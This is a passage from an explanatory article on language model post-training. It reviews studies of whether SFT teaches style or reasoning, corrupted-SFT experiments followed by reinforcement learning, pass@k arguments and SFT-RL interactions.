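The probes correctly classified statements as true or false nearly all the time for every model, with or without negation. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. These models already contained the information, and post-training trained them to use it, much as the access reading predicts.

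But post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes again did well but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the models less able to tell the two apart. When he added 2,000 correctly labeled examples from news texts to one set of fine-tuning data, the answers improved on newspaper and textbook material but became systematically wrong on chat messages. These results also count against the idea that post-training changes only style, since a small dataset can evidently change a model's judgments.

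### Eight wrong sums and a long reinforcement stage

Developers of reasoning models often follow SFT with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tests how good the SFT data has to be in this setup, using GSM8K and OLMo-2-1B, a base model with one billion parameters.

Some of the training sets consisted of real solutions with errors inserted. Others had only three-line examples that showed the layout of a solution, including one that gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Reinforcement learning then used the full set of 7,473 problems, with correct answers, for 40,000 steps of eight attempts each. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right.

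| SFT data | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| About 6,900 correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| The same number, all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | About 60% |
| 8 correct three-line sums | | 60.9% |
| 8 wrong three-line sums | | 69.3% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the form of a solution and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning. Their result supports the view that SFT teaches style, and the evidence is unusually clean because the eight sums can't have taught the model to solve word problems, and half of the eight-sum runs used false arithmetic.

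Wrong sums are unlikely to be better than right ones, so the 8-point gap between the last two rows probably reflects variation between runs. The advantage over real solutions is better supported, because it held for nearly all of the three-line datasets, which ranged from 8 to 256 examples. This advantage may come partly from the amount of training. The model received only eight updates from eight examples but nearly 7,000 from the real solutions, which may have made it less likely to try other approaches.

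Format also affects the scores, because the grading program accepted an answer only if it followed a row of hash marks, which a model without SFT may fail to write. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model without SFT solved 80.1% of the problems, and the models with SFT were less than 10 points ahead. SFT seems to have made success much more frequent without greatly expanding the set of problems the model could solve.

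### Did reinforcement learning add the ability?

Counting many attempts is also a way to test whether reinforcement learning itself adds anything. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts, called pass@k, is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises the success rate per attempt to 90% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem.

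*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this test and finds that base models already produce correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Luck is a serious concern with so many attempts, because 1,024 random guesses on an AIME problem have about a 64% chance of including the right answer. The researchers therefore checked some math solutions by hand and used coding problems, where a guess is unlikely to pass the tests.

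Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble taking a model beyond what its base model can solve, because the model gets no reward, and so learns nothing, from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a planned sequence of problems can get around this. The trained model solved problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts. Such a result counts against the access reading for those problems, but it would not support the style reading or the sufficiency reading. It is also little evidence about small SFT sets, since the new ability came from reinforcement learning.

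### What a small fine-tuning set then means

The number of SFT examples doesn't measure how much training a model needed when a large reinforcement learning stage follows. DeepSeek-R1 started with only thousands of long worked solutions, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Reinforcement learning came next, then SFT on about 800,000 examples, and then more reinforcement learning.

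The number of reinforcement learning problems can also mislead. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage with 3,995 problems that raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%. But the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and it had already gone through SFT on other reasoning problems. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the stronger claim that a single reinforcement learning example can match a whole dataset, and links the conflicting findings to how well the model already suits the task.

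Developers also need to judge an SFT dataset differently if reinforcement learning comes next. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly but led to worse final results than training on random ones. Making eight passes through the same data instead of two improved scores after SFT but worsened them after reinforcement learning. The repetition that helped with Kopiczko and colleagues' small datasets could therefore hurt results if reinforcement learning follows.

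Kang and colleagues found that more SFT examples improved Mistral-NeMo-12B both before and after reinforcement learning. More examples also improved Qwen3-4B before reinforcement learning, but its final score stayed about the same. The researchers could predict final results better from pass@k with a large $k$, or from how well the model predicted held-out solutions, than from its accuracy after SFT.
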